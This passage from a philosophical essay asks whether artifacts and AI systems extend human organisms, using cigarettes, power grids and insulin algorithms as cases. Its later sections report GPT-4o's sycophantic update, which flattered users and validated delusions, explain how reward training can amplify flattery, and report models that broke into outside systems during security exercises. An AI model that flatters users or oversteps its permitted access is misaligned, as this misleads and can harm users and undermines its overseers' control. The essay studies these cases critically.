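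It is less clear which of the smoker's goals should count. Many smokers want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving, which earlier cigarettes helped create. If the person's real goal is to quit, the next cigarette works against it. It still seems right to say that the cigarette has the function of relieving the craving and that its user would be better off without this function, since people can have goals they regret.

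The manufacturer has a different goal, making money, which an addictive product serves well. Baumard and colleagues explain some harmful cultural products by such conflicts. Rainmaking rituals, for instance, don't produce rain for the clients who pay for them, but they earn money for the specialists who perform them. Similarly, a cigarette might have one function for the smoker and another for the company. The company is a bit like the barnacle that makes a crab care for its eggs, except that the smoker, unlike the crab, gets some of what they want.

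None of these functions comes from the smoker's need to stay alive. A coat helps keep the body warm, whereas smoking puts extra strain on it. Saying that a cigarette extends the smoker's biology can only mean that it serves a desire the smoker's brain is capable of having.

### A contraceptive that fails

Contraceptives are harder to reconcile with the idea that artifacts serve their users' genes. If a condom tears and the couple have a healthy baby, the condom has malfunctioned, but the tear has put more copies of the couple's alleles into the next generation. If the condom's function were to spread those alleles, the torn condom would have performed it better than an intact one.

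Contraceptives sometimes help people raise more surviving children, which a defender of the genetic view could cite as support. Parents who wait before having another baby may take better care of the ones they have, and avoiding a dangerous pregnancy can save a woman's life. But condoms have the same function for couples who never want children.

Baumard and colleagues could reply that selection gave people desires for sex, status and healthy children, and that contraceptives are a clever way to satisfy some of these desires at once. They explicitly say that the cognitive system is adaptive, not everything people do with it. This reply may explain why people want contraceptives, but it drops the link to reproductive success that made the beaver's dam an extended phenotype.

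Culture helps explain the desire for small families too. *Niche construction in the human sciences* describes a model in which a norm favoring more education spreads first and a preference for fewer children follows, so the birth rate falls. Contraceptives can also change the culture that produced them. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* lists birth control with agriculture and printing among technologies that have overturned established norms and practices.

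On Millikan's version of the selected-effects account, a condom gets its function from the intention to prevent pregnancy, so the account does not need to appeal to the spread of alleles. On the goal-contribution account, the condom serves the couple's goal of not having a baby, even though biologists count reproduction among the goals of organisms in general. On both accounts, the function comes from people's purposes, which can conflict with the success of their genes.

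An artifact can serve someone else's purpose rather than its user's. If a government forces women to use contraceptives to slow population growth, the devices affect the women's bodies just as they would if the women had chosen them. But they serve the government's goal and may frustrate the women's. A description of what the contraceptives are for would leave out the most important fact if it didn't include whose goal they serve.

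### A grid with millions of users

A power grid has no single maker or user. Engineers, companies and governments usually build it over many decades, joining lines and power stations that their predecessors designed for other conditions. Its customers, including hospitals, steel mills and households, use electricity for different purposes, some of which conflict, but they all need it at a suitable voltage. The grid's function is to deliver that electricity, and this function seems to come from all of those purposes together rather than from any one of them.

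In some ways an electrical grid is more like an organism than a coat is, because it regulates itself. When people draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. Control systems detect the fall and make power stations produce more, much as a body responds to a drop in temperature by producing more heat. The experimental evidence for regulation is far better for grids than for the air in termite mounds, since engineers design and test the grid's controls.

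The grid and its users also depend on each other. Electricity pumps the water and refrigerates the food of the people who repair the lines. A defender of the organizational account could therefore say that the grid has an intrinsic function in a larger system, the society that maintains it and that it helps to maintain. The defender would then not need to identify a single user. But a society isn't much like a termite colony, because most of its members are unrelated and have their own goals. The grid may be good for the society as a whole but bad for the people living next to a coal-fired power station.

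*Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* argues that new technologies force people to adapt, and that the benefits and harms are uneven because some people have more resources for adapting. During a long blackout, for example, a family with a generator can keep its food cold while its neighbors' food spoils. Both get electricity from the grid on ordinary days, but the neighbors depend on it more because they have no other source.

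Blackouts also make it harder to say when a grid is malfunctioning. If a power station fails on a very hot day, operators may cut off one neighborhood to prevent the whole grid from collapsing. An animal's body makes a similar trade-off when it slows digestion during hard exercise, but that trade-off serves the goals of the one animal that the stomach and leg muscles belong to. The people in the neighborhood have their own goals, and they may reasonably say that the grid has failed them even if the operators ran it exactly as they should have.

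## Whether AI systems are extensions of human organisms

Like power grids, AI systems tend to have many makers and even more users. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. The model's makers arguably include everyone who produced that writing, as well as the engineers who trained the model. Other AI systems are much smaller and do a single job, such as calculating a dose of insulin.

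In *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Extended Phenotypes, and the Bio-Evolutionary Anthropocene Hypothesis*, Rodrigues (2026) argues that all AI systems belong to the human extended phenotype. He reasons that today's systems couldn't exist without people, who design the algorithms, build the computers and supply the energy.

### What dependence shows

AI systems do depend on humans, but depending on an organism doesn't make something part of its extended phenotype. A cuckoo chick depends completely on the reed warbler that feeds it but is not part of the warbler's phenotype. A heron's footprints couldn't exist without the heron, and they aren't part of its phenotype either. Likavčan (2026) points out in *Substrate-Agnostic 3x* that any sign of technology on another planet would also be a sign of life, because technology depends on living things to make it. That makes technology good evidence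 of living things, as footprints are good evidence of herons, but it doesn't show that technology is part of its makers' phenotype.

An AI system would pass Dawkins's test only if genetic differences between people caused differences between models, and those differences helped the alleles responsible to spread. Rodrigues doesn't identify any such genetic difference. Suppose, though, that an allele makes people slightly more careful, and that careful engineers train models that give better medical advice. The allele would then affect the model. But if 100 million people use the model, and it helps each of them raise 1% more children, people without the allele gain just as much as people with it, so the allele becomes no more common. Beavers mostly avoid this problem because those that share a dam tend to be close relatives, whereas almost none of a chatbot's users are closely related to the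 people who built it.

AI systems would easily pass the looser test that Baumard and colleagues apply to cathedrals, but so would nearly everything else people make on purpose.

An AI system's dependence on people is evidence that its functions are derived from theirs, but it isn't proof, because whether a function is derived depends on whose needs or goals it serves. Most bulldog mothers need a cesarean section, so the breed depends on people to continue, but a bulldog's heart still serves the bulldog's own needs.

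Rodrigues also says that, for now, AI depends on humans but humans don't depend on AI, because they can exist without it. That is true of humanity as a whole, but some people with diabetes now have an algorithm that adjusts their blood sugar every few minutes. They are the best candidates for having an AI system as an organ.

### A pancreas in three parts

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, a hormone that helps move glucose from the blood into the body's tissues. People with the disease have to supply the insulin themselves. Taking too little lets blood glucose rise, which damages blood vessels and can eventually kill, while taking too much can lower it until the person passes out.

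Automated insulin delivery does part of the pancreas's job with three devices. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, the plan for a trial with 244 adults, lists one such set: a wearable glucose sensor, a smartphone app that contains the algorithm, and an insulin pump. The sensor measures glucose every few minutes. The algorithm predicts where glucose is heading and chooses a dose, and the pump delivers it under the skin. The effect then shows up in later readings, which closes the loop. A much simplified version of the calculation is

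extra insulin = (predicted glucose − target glucose) ÷ fall in glucose per unit of insulin

Suppose a person's glucose is predicted to reach 190 milligrams per deciliter of blood, the target is 110, and a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. The person then needs two more units. Because injected insulin keeps working for hours, a conservative algorithm gives only part of this at once and recalculates after the next reading. Its prediction also has to account for insulin left over from earlier doses, or it would keep giving more insulin for the same rise.

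Meals are difficult for automated insulin systems because food can raise glucose faster than insulin delivered under the skin can lower it. Commercial systems therefore work best if users announce each meal. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that don't need these announcements. People with diabetes and their families built the first automated systems years before any company sold one, and later added a way to handle unannounced meals. When glucose rises unexpectedly, their algorithm gives a quick series of small doses, and it has to cut back rapidly once the rise stops.

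An unannounced meal tests how well a system regulates glucose, much as extra carbon dioxide would test how well termites regulate their air. Researchers usually judge the response by time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, tested an open-source system on 73 adults with type 1 diabetes. Everyone announced meals for the first 12 weeks. For the next 12, 36 randomly chosen participants stopped and the other 37 continued. At the end, time in range was 66% for those who had stopped and 69% for the others. After the researchers adjusted for each group's earlier results, the difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day. The true difference could plausibly be as large as an hour and a half, or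 there could be none. According to Lal and colleagues, the two groups ate similar amounts of carbohydrate, so the people who stopped announcing meals don't seem to have helped the system by eating less of it.

A newer commercial algorithm, MiniMed's Vivera, did less well without meal announcements. MedTech Dive reports that the company designed it on a simulator with about 20,000 virtual patients. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes its first trial in people, in which 24 adults used it for three three-week periods. Their time in range was 82.3% when they announced every meal, 73.8% when they announced none, and 76.7% when they announced meals as they pleased. Announcing no meals, rather than all of them, reduced time in range by about two hours a day. The participants' diabetes was already well controlled, so the results may not apply to people whose diabetes is less well controlled.

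The insulin system still has fewer ways to respond than a healthy pancreas. It can add insulin or stop adding it, but it can't remove insulin or, as a pancreas does, release glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Users may therefore have to manage exercise themselves, because it often lowers glucose. The algorithm also has no data to act on if the sensor fails, and it can't adjust the insulin if the phone is in another room.

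Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes new standards for systems that claim to be fully automatic. The standards require these systems to work without any announcements and class them by the percentage of time they keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL, which is tighter than the usual range. The top class requires more than 90%, and the lowest requires more than 50%, which corresponds to roughly 70% in the usual range. By that rough conversion, Vivera without announcements would meet the glucose standard for the lowest class, and the open-source system would narrowly miss it.

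Even so, the benefits are large. *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes*, which combines the results of many trials, estimates that fully automatic systems give about 25 percentage points more time in range than an ordinary pump. The best systems in which users announce their meals give about 24, so most of the benefit comes from automating the doses between meals. In type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a gain of 22 points, or more than five hours a day.

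### Does it matter that the algorithm is AI?

Many insulin algorithms are conventional control programs, which most people wouldn't call AI. UVA Health's *UVA study adds artificial intelligence software to artificial pancreas* (2024) describes the first clinical trial of one that used a trained neural network, the kind of program also used in chatbots. This algorithm kept glucose in range for almost exactly as long as the advanced system it was compared with, and used much less computing.

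*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a later trial, with six adults, of a neural network small enough to run on existing devices. According to a review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, the network took up about 1/300 of the storage of the previous version. In 99% of cases, its small doses differed from those of the original algorithm by less than 0.032 units. When participants did not announce meals, their glucose was in the target range 67.7% of the time.

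Six people are too few to show how well the network works in general, but the comparison of doses shows that replacing the older algorithm with a neural network hardly changed what the system did for the body. If the system works as an organ, it does so because of its place in the loop, which it could also fill without AI.

Whether the system is part of the person is harder to decide. The user keeps it working by replacing the sensor and refilling the pump, and can adjust its glucose target, which is one reason to count it as part of the person. In the Vivera trial, most people kept a target of 100 mg/dL although the system allowed 90. But a pump still in its box at the pharmacy already has the function of delivering insulin, so that function, like an unsold coat's, seems to be derived.

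The systems that patients built raise the same difficulty for the organizational account as a home-knitted sweater. On that account, such a system might have a function for the patient who programmed it but be merely useful to a stranger who downloaded her code.

### Advice instead of insulin

An algorithm can improve someone's glucose levels even when the person adjusts the insulin. UVA Health's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) describes a 16-week trial in which 30 people adjusted their own insulin. Some received a weekly recommendation from an algorithm that analyzed the last two weeks of readings from a glucose sensor, while the others relied on checking their own blood sugar. Time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% in the algorithm group and from 50.2% to 55.3% in the other group. The algorithm group's gain was about 16 percentage points larger,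 a benefit not far short of the average for automatic pumps, though the trial was too small to establish the size of the benefit.

The algorithm is also part of a feedback loop, but each cycle takes a week and depends on a person who can ignore the advice. It can correct a dose that is usually too low, but it can't adjust for a single meal. It is more like a doctor than a pancreas, and people don't usually consider a doctor part of the patient's body, however much the doctor helps.

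A general chatbot is even further from being an organ. ChatGPT has no readings of its user's glucose, temperature or oxygen unless someone supplies them, and it has no pump or heater to change them, so it does nothing if the user's glucose falls during the night. It might help the user count the carbohydrates in a meal, as a cookbook might. If someone connected a language model to a sensor and a pump, it would take the algorithm's place in the loop. The model would then do physiological work for that person, but not for someone who used it to write emails.

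Writing emails can still be one of the chatbot's functions on the goal-contribution account, because the chatbot only has to serve a goal regularly, as a kite does. But calling the chatbot an extension of its user's physiology would be a mistake.

### Words that people pick up from chatbots

A chatbot can also change the surroundings in which people live and learn. One of the better-measured changes is in vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words unusually often, including "delve," "meticulous" and "showcase." "Delve" soon became more common in scientific abstracts, but writers may have pasted it in from ChatGPT. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The latest version of their study covers podcasts up to April 2026. They removed episodes that sounded scripted,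 which left about 825,000 episodes, or 737,000 hours of conversation.

To find the words ChatGPT uses more often than people do, the researchers had its models rewrite human texts and noted which words became more common. They then estimated how the use of each word would have changed without ChatGPT. They based each estimate on a mix of other words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do and that had followed the same trend before it came out in November 2022.

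In science and technology podcasts, "delve" turned up in 44% more episodes than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's launch. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, although the evidence was clear for only 13 of them. The researchers found no similar rise when they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on earlier dates.

The effect on "delve" was smaller elsewhere, at about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a sample covering all subjects. In sports podcasts, the word became slightly less common. "Delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell well below its expected level, perhaps because speakers had learned to recognize it as a sign of AI writing. Newer models also use it less. "Boast," "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common.

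Podcasts can't show whether speakers got these words from a chatbot or from one another. So Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told it to use one synonym over another, such as "mug" instead of "cup." Afterward the participants spent three minutes on unrelated tasks and then described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

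This is good evidence that people learn words from chatbots without meaning to. It is weaker evidence that they keep using the words, since three minutes is a short time. People also pick up words from other people to about the same extent. But hundreds of millions of people talk with the same few models, which Yakura and colleagues think could make language more uniform.

In a commentary on language models and human culture, Sahin raises a similar worry about learning. Most models train mainly on Western and English-language sources, so people who learn from them may encounter only a narrow part of what humanity knows. Children may also practice some skills less if a chatbot does the work for them. These concerns are reasonable, but Sahin offers no new measurements, and the fact that people use the word "meticulous" more often is weak evidence that they have started to think differently.

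### Changes in culture and changes in genes

A podcaster who starts saying "delve" has the same alleles as before. Learning affects how one person develops, and culture can pass the result on to others, but neither is a change in natural selection. AI would change selection on people only if it made some alleles more or less successful.

Chatbots could change how common some human alleles are. If heavy chatbot users had fewer children, and some alleles made heavy use more likely, those alleles would become rarer. But such an effect would be very hard to detect so soon. ChatGPT has been available for four years, about a seventh of a human generation. Even after a full generation, an allele that started at 50% and left 5% more copies than its alternative would have reached only about 51%.

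Insulin itself is a more convincing case. Before doctors began to use it in 1922, children with type 1 diabetes usually died within a year or two. Many now grow up and have children of their own, so selection against alleles that raise the risk of the disease has presumably weakened. The bacteria inside aphids lost a gene in much the same way, once they no longer needed it. But people had injected insulin for decades before anyone automated the doses, so the algorithm accounts for little of this change.

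Cultural changes sometimes lead to genetic ones, as dairying probably did. If chatbots ever have such an effect, it will be as part of the human environment, and that wouldn't make them part of the human organism.

### Could people inherit an AI system?

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey asks what it would take for something people make to become an inherited part of them. He thinks beaver dams, termite mounds and hammers don't qualify. Each generation has to rebuild them, and a beaver and its dam don't reproduce together as a pair. Such artifacts can change selection on their makers, but they don't create a new kind of individual for selection to act on.

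The point about rebuilding is not very convincing by itself. Some burrows last for generations, while a heart isn't passed on to offspring, so each embryo has to build its own. Genes carry the instructions for building a heart from parent to offspring, but they also carry at least some of the instructions for building a dam.

Rainey's point about descent is stronger. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. A mother passes copies of her mitochondria to each child through the egg, so if hers differ from her neighbor's, her children's will too. Because mitochondria are copied from parent to offspring, as dams are not, selection can act on cells and mitochondria together.

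Language comes closer, because nearly every child acquires one from the people around it and could hardly grow up normally without it. Still, Rainey thinks that language is not a partner in a new individual, since it has no evolutionary interests apart from those of its speakers. He describes three routes by which AI might go further:

- An AI system, or a network of them, coordinates human life and lasts for a long time without reproducing. It may change selection on people, but it doesn't normally form a new individual with them.
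- AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve. Some become so closely tied to people that the two succeed or fail together, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their host cells.
- People make an AI system that every child receives from its parents and needs in order to develop normally.

Rainey's example of the third route is a society that requires everyone to have an AI device, which parents transfer to their children. He admits that the example is naive, but it helps show what is missing today. Children in different families use the same few chatbots, and companies replace the underlying models every year or so, so children don't get a copy of the version their parents had. Even in Rainey's imagined society, a manufacturer that updated every device overnight would erase the differences between families that selection requires.

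He asks a more demanding question than whether artifacts can be extensions of organisms. An insulin device can do the work of a pancreas for someone whose children will never need the device. But his argument shows that neither usefulness nor complete dependence would be enough to make a person and an AI system a single evolving unit.

### Are AI agents niche constructors?

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski claim that some agents already construct niches. One of their examples is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which changes the software it works on and so changes the conditions for its own later work. Another is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can give robots new skills, which then give agents more to do. In a third example, agents took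 12 hours to make 110 improvements to a program for training small language models.

Niche construction theory doesn't seem to exclude agents for being made of software. Likavčan argues that an altered environment can shape what comes later no matter what kind of agent altered it, and he would apply the theory to agents made of any material. The equations for the burrowing animals whose digging improved the soil would work equally well for burrowing robots, as long as the robots reproduced.

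But in those equations, the soil also affects which animals leave more young. Baciak and colleagues' examples show agents changing their surroundings. They don't show that the changed surroundings affect which agents spread. A test might let two competing agents work on separate copies of the same software for some months, then swap half of the copies. If each agent did better on software it had altered itself, customers might stay with it, and its developers might train more models like it. The agent's work would then have changed selection on its own kind.

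The training program comes closest to this, because it affects what later models are like. But a better program helps anyone who uses it, including the developers of rival models.

Baciak and colleagues also leave unclear what is supposed to be evolving. They describe AI laboratories as the organisms, competing for money, computing power and staff, but they describe agents as the niche constructors. If the laboratories are the organisms, an agent such as Claude Code is more like a body part, such as a beaver's teeth, than a whole animal. According to Gabora, evolutionary archaeologists made a similar mistake when they treated pots both as human traits and as a population of their own.

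If the AI agents are instead the population, what they build could affect their own evolutionary success, because companies copy successful models and retire others. This would hold even though people do the selecting, just as wheat changes the soil it grows in even though farmers select it.

A wheat plant also has a more immediate stake, since it will wither if it ruins its soil. If a coding agent ruins a program, the people who needed the program bear the loss, while the numbers that make up the agent's model stay unchanged on a disk, much as an empty snail shell stays on the seabed. Developers might retire the model because of its mistakes, but until then it doesn't have to do anything to keep itself from running down.

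Niche construction theory doesn't require this second kind of stake, so agents could be niche constructors without being anything like organisms. We would then learn little about what their work is for by calling them niche constructors. Termites need the ventilation their mound provides because they would suffocate without fresh air, but when an agent repairs a hospital's scheduling software, the patients and staff are the ones who need it to work.

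## What an AI system is for when designer, training and user disagree

A chatbot's designers may intend one thing while its users want another, and its training may have favored behavior that neither asked for. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) lists several criteria philosophers have used to identify an artifact's function, including the designer's intentions, the users' practices and goals, and the artifact's history of selection. A corkscrew has the same function by all of these criteria, but GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, did not after OpenAI updated it in April 2025. The updated model flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

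### How training selects behavior

The inventor of a chestnut peeler can draw every blade. A language model contains billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text, and nobody chooses them one by one. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains how it updates ChatGPT. It starts with a model that can already predict text, and trains it to imitate good answers by people or other models. Then comes reinforcement learning, which works roughly like this:

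1. The model receives a prompt and writes some answers.
2. Reward signals score each answer for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like it.
3. The training program adjusts the model's numbers slightly, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The program repeats these steps with other prompts.

Over many rounds, the model accumulates adjustments that raise its scores. The designers decide what to score and how much each score counts, but not how the model gets high scores.

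OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives an example in which a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The poem doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern, and an answer that praises its vivid details without mentioning this breaks OpenAI's rules.

Suppose that people who compare a flattering answer with a frank one choose the flattering one 62% of the time. A standard statistical model of such choices would give the flattering answer a score 0.5 higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized form of training. If all flattering answers get the same score, and so do all frank ones, their result becomes

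ratio of flattering to frank answers after training = ratio before training × e^(pressure × difference in score)

Pressure measures how far training can move the model from its starting point to get higher scores. If 20% of the answers were flattering before training, the share rises to 29% at a pressure of 1, 65% at a pressure of 4 and 93% at a pressure of 8. A fairly mild preference for flattery among raters can therefore make almost all of the model's answers flattering.

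More generally, Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the frequency of a behavior by

change in frequency = covariance of the behavior with e^(pressure × score) ÷ average of e^(pressure × score)

The covariance is positive if answers with the behavior tend to have higher values of e^(pressure × score). In 1970 George Price published an equation of the same form for natural selection, with reproductive success as the weight. Like natural selection, this kind of training needs variation. It can't make flattery more common in a model that never flatters, just as selection can't spread an allele that no animal carries.

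The behavior with the higher average score doesn't always spread. Under strong selection pressure, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can make flattery more common even if frank answers score better on average.

Unlike animals, answers don't reproduce, and the training program calculates its adjustments instead of relying on random mutations. But anyone who counts a designer's trial and error as selection should probably count training too, since in both cases a feature exists because of what earlier versions of it did.

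### The flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. It combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published four days after the release, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

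Selection continued after training, when people had to decide whether to release the model. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured flattery, and the company released the model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated these events for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Decoder's summary of their findings, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that this version did best in user tests because people came back to it more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. In its own, milder account, OpenAI says that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

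### Was the flattery a malfunction?

The answer depends on where the model's function comes from.

| Source of the function | What the model was for | Was the flattery a malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's stated intention | Helping users without flattering them | Yes |
| Selection in training | Giving answers that score well | No, if flattery raised the scores |
| User's wish | Whatever the user wanted from the answer | No for a user who wanted praise, yes for one who wanted an honest opinion |
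| User's good | Leaving the user better off | Usually |

**The designer's intention.** Two weeks before the update, OpenAI had written that its assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, uses the update as an example of a model departing from them. But a company can have several intentions. OpenAI acknowledges that its objectives, which include being useful, preventing serious harm and keeping its own license to operate, can conflict. If some managers mainly wanted people to use ChatGPT more often, the update did what they intended. Still, the published intention seems to have the better claim to be the company's, because OpenAI judged the update by it and withdrew the model.

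**Selection in training.** On the selected-effects account, it matters whether the ratings favored flattery itself or only agreement in general. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked at three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreement, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with the rest ties. In the collection with the weakest preference, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. People often preferred agreement when the user was right. If OpenAI's users rated answers the same way, they may have been rewarding deserved praise, and praise for bad haiku could have been a side effect, like the heart's thumping.

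There is some evidence against this more innocent explanation. One of the three collections comes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer, which is fairly similar to giving a thumbs-up. When a user was right about a matter of fact, the more agreeable answer won 14 percentage points more often than it lost. When a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the margin was 23 points. People may reward agreement more when they are wrong, at least on some subjects. OpenAI's accounts don't include its users' ratings, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right for GPT-4o.

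A user who shares a haiku may want a compliment or help writing better haiku, and many want both. A thumbs-up records only what the user thought of an answer at the time. OpenAI's document lets users override some of its rules, including the one on honesty, but only through explicit instructions. By that standard, a rating is too indirect to count as a request for flattery. Users also disagreed with one another. Those in the test group seemed to like the new model, but its release led to a public backlash.

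**The user's good.** The flattery from ChatGPT's April update probably did most users little harm, such as making them overrate their own writing, but it could seriously harm someone in a crisis. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The investigation covered much more than the few days of the April update, and it doesn't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. Still, the cases suggest that a chatbot doesn't always help people when it pleases them. Flattery, like a cigarette, could satisfy a desire that the user would have been better off not satisfying.

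The law sometimes gives priority to the designer's stated purpose, as the European Union's AI Act does for systems it considers high-risk (Ferrario, 2026, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*). Before such a system goes on the market, its provider has to show that it meets the requirements for its intended purpose, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But a system can keep its purpose and still get worse. Ferrario imagines a program that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a month of overnight updates, its accuracy is unchanged, but its explanations have become useless and some clinicians stop trusting it. Ferrario recommends that providers state a system's purpose precisely enough to test. That seems right, and it applies to the GPT-4o update too, because OpenAI had a rule against flattery but didn't test for flattery before deciding to release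 the update.

### Breeding dogs and training models

Selective breeding also combines human purposes with results that nobody planned. Breeders choose which dogs will mate, but they can't choose every trait of the puppies. People who bred bulldogs for broad heads also got difficult births, a side effect that serves no one's purpose. A collie's herding does have a function, which is to move sheep, because shepherds kept the dogs that were good at it. Some collies also herd running children, doing what breeders selected them to do but in a situation the breeders didn't have in mind.

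If the ratings mostly rewarded deserved praise, the updated GPT-4o was applying a trained behavior in the wrong place when it flattered users, like a collie herding children. If the ratings rewarded flattery itself, then, like a collie herding sheep for a breeder who never meant to produce a sheepdog, the model was doing what it had been trained to do, even though its designers hadn't intended it.

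An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how a reasonable-sounding test can have this kind of result. They trained versions of a small language model, using another AI system to grade them on criteria that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, these models inappropriately agreed with users about three percentage points more often than models whose criteria played down the same values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had looked for values likely to cause it. When they picked values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

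A model's behavior also depends on its surroundings, as a burrow's shape depends on the soil. In tests of 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, without any further training. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make flattery worse in some cases. So a model can flatter more or less without any difference in what training selected.

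Trained systems also pose a problem for the selected-effects account that spider webs don't. On Millikan's version, a tool gets a derived function from the intention behind it. Designers use training to carry out an intention, so OpenAI would give GPT-4o the function of helping people without flattering them. But training is also a selection process, which could give the model the function of pleasing whoever rates its answers. A defender of the account could rank the two sources or accept both. Accepting both seems better, since it explains why the update could succeed by one standard and fail by another.

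### When a model works too hard at its task

Flattery is a fairly mild fault compared with those described in an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026, which covered four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and too readily explained away evidence of possible harm, but it found no sign of goals beyond those tasks.

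The models malfunctioned, since Anthropic didn't intend them to attack anyone. But a torn web fails because it does too little, whereas these models did harm by working persistently and skillfully. Organisms can have faults of this kind too. In type 1 diabetes, for example, immune cells can still kill, but they kill the wrong cells. Similarly, the models' skill and persistence worked much as their designers intended, but the restraint that should have stopped them failed.

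A derived-function view can therefore describe the incidents as more than a fault. It can distinguish the models' capacities that were performing their functions from those that were not, and trace all of those functions to people. It would be harder to apply to a model that pursued an end nobody had given it and training had never favored. That pursuit would have nothing to derive a function from, so the view could only treat it as a fault.

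It is less clear whether training selected for the recklessness itself. Persistence probably earned high scores, because a model that keeps trying solves more problems. If the scores had also favored milder forms of the same biased reasoning, those forms should have become more common during training. Anthropic found that they did not, and it could not identify a single cause.

A choice by Anthropic's staff may have contributed to the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. They had trained two versions of the model and preferred the one they found more usable, which had gone without some of the training meant to teach models when to stop. The company now thinks omitting this training was a mistake. As with OpenAI's update, people chose a model for a quality they could notice in ordinary use, and the model also had a trait they had not chosen it for.

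### The human sources of a model's purposes

Some philosophers think that an AI system's purposes remain human even when its behavior surprises its designers. *Extended human agency* (Noller 2024) argues that AI is an extension of human action, rather than just a tool or a humanlike agent. Human purposes enter an AI system through its data, because people write texts for reasons and the system learns patterns from those texts. They also enter through its algorithms, which are procedures for solving problems that someone has posed. Noller distinguishes intelligence that carries out a purpose given to it from intelligence that sets its own. GPT-4o's flattery seems to belong to the first kind, because people wrote the examples of flattery it learned from and supplied the ratings used to train it.

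Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* summarizes a related argument by the philosophers Ken Archer and Harald Wiltsche, which begins with perception. A cup still looks like the same cup as we walk around it, and words such as "red" and "round" express the stable features we find in experience. A language model learns how people relate such words, so it builds on an understanding of the world that people already had. The summary therefore calls AI "a derived form of intelligence".

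This is a plausible account of where many of a model's abilities come from, but it doesn't settle what those abilities are for. Children learn language from other people and then use it to get what they want. Archer and Wiltsche also argue that experience corrects people's beliefs, whereas AI systems extend patterns in text. That contrast is too sharp for models trained by reinforcement learning. As Shapira and colleagues note, the reward can come from testing whether a program works or from a proof checker, so something other than human writing can correct the model.

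In *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, Archer and Wiltsche partly acknowledge that what people produce can become independent of them, writing that the structures of thought can exist outside the organisms that produce them and "take on a life of their own". Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, likewise holds that language models reflect human purposes but also add new ones to human life when they filter, rank and generate content. He discusses the objection that companies often design digital systems to serve interests that conflict with their users'. If a chatbot praises someone's bad business plan and the person comes back more often as a result, the chatbot seems to extend the company's agency more than the user's.

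Selection in training can also give a model functions that nobody intended. If GPT-4o flattered people because flattering answers had scored well, then on the selected-effects account the flattery had the function of earning approval.

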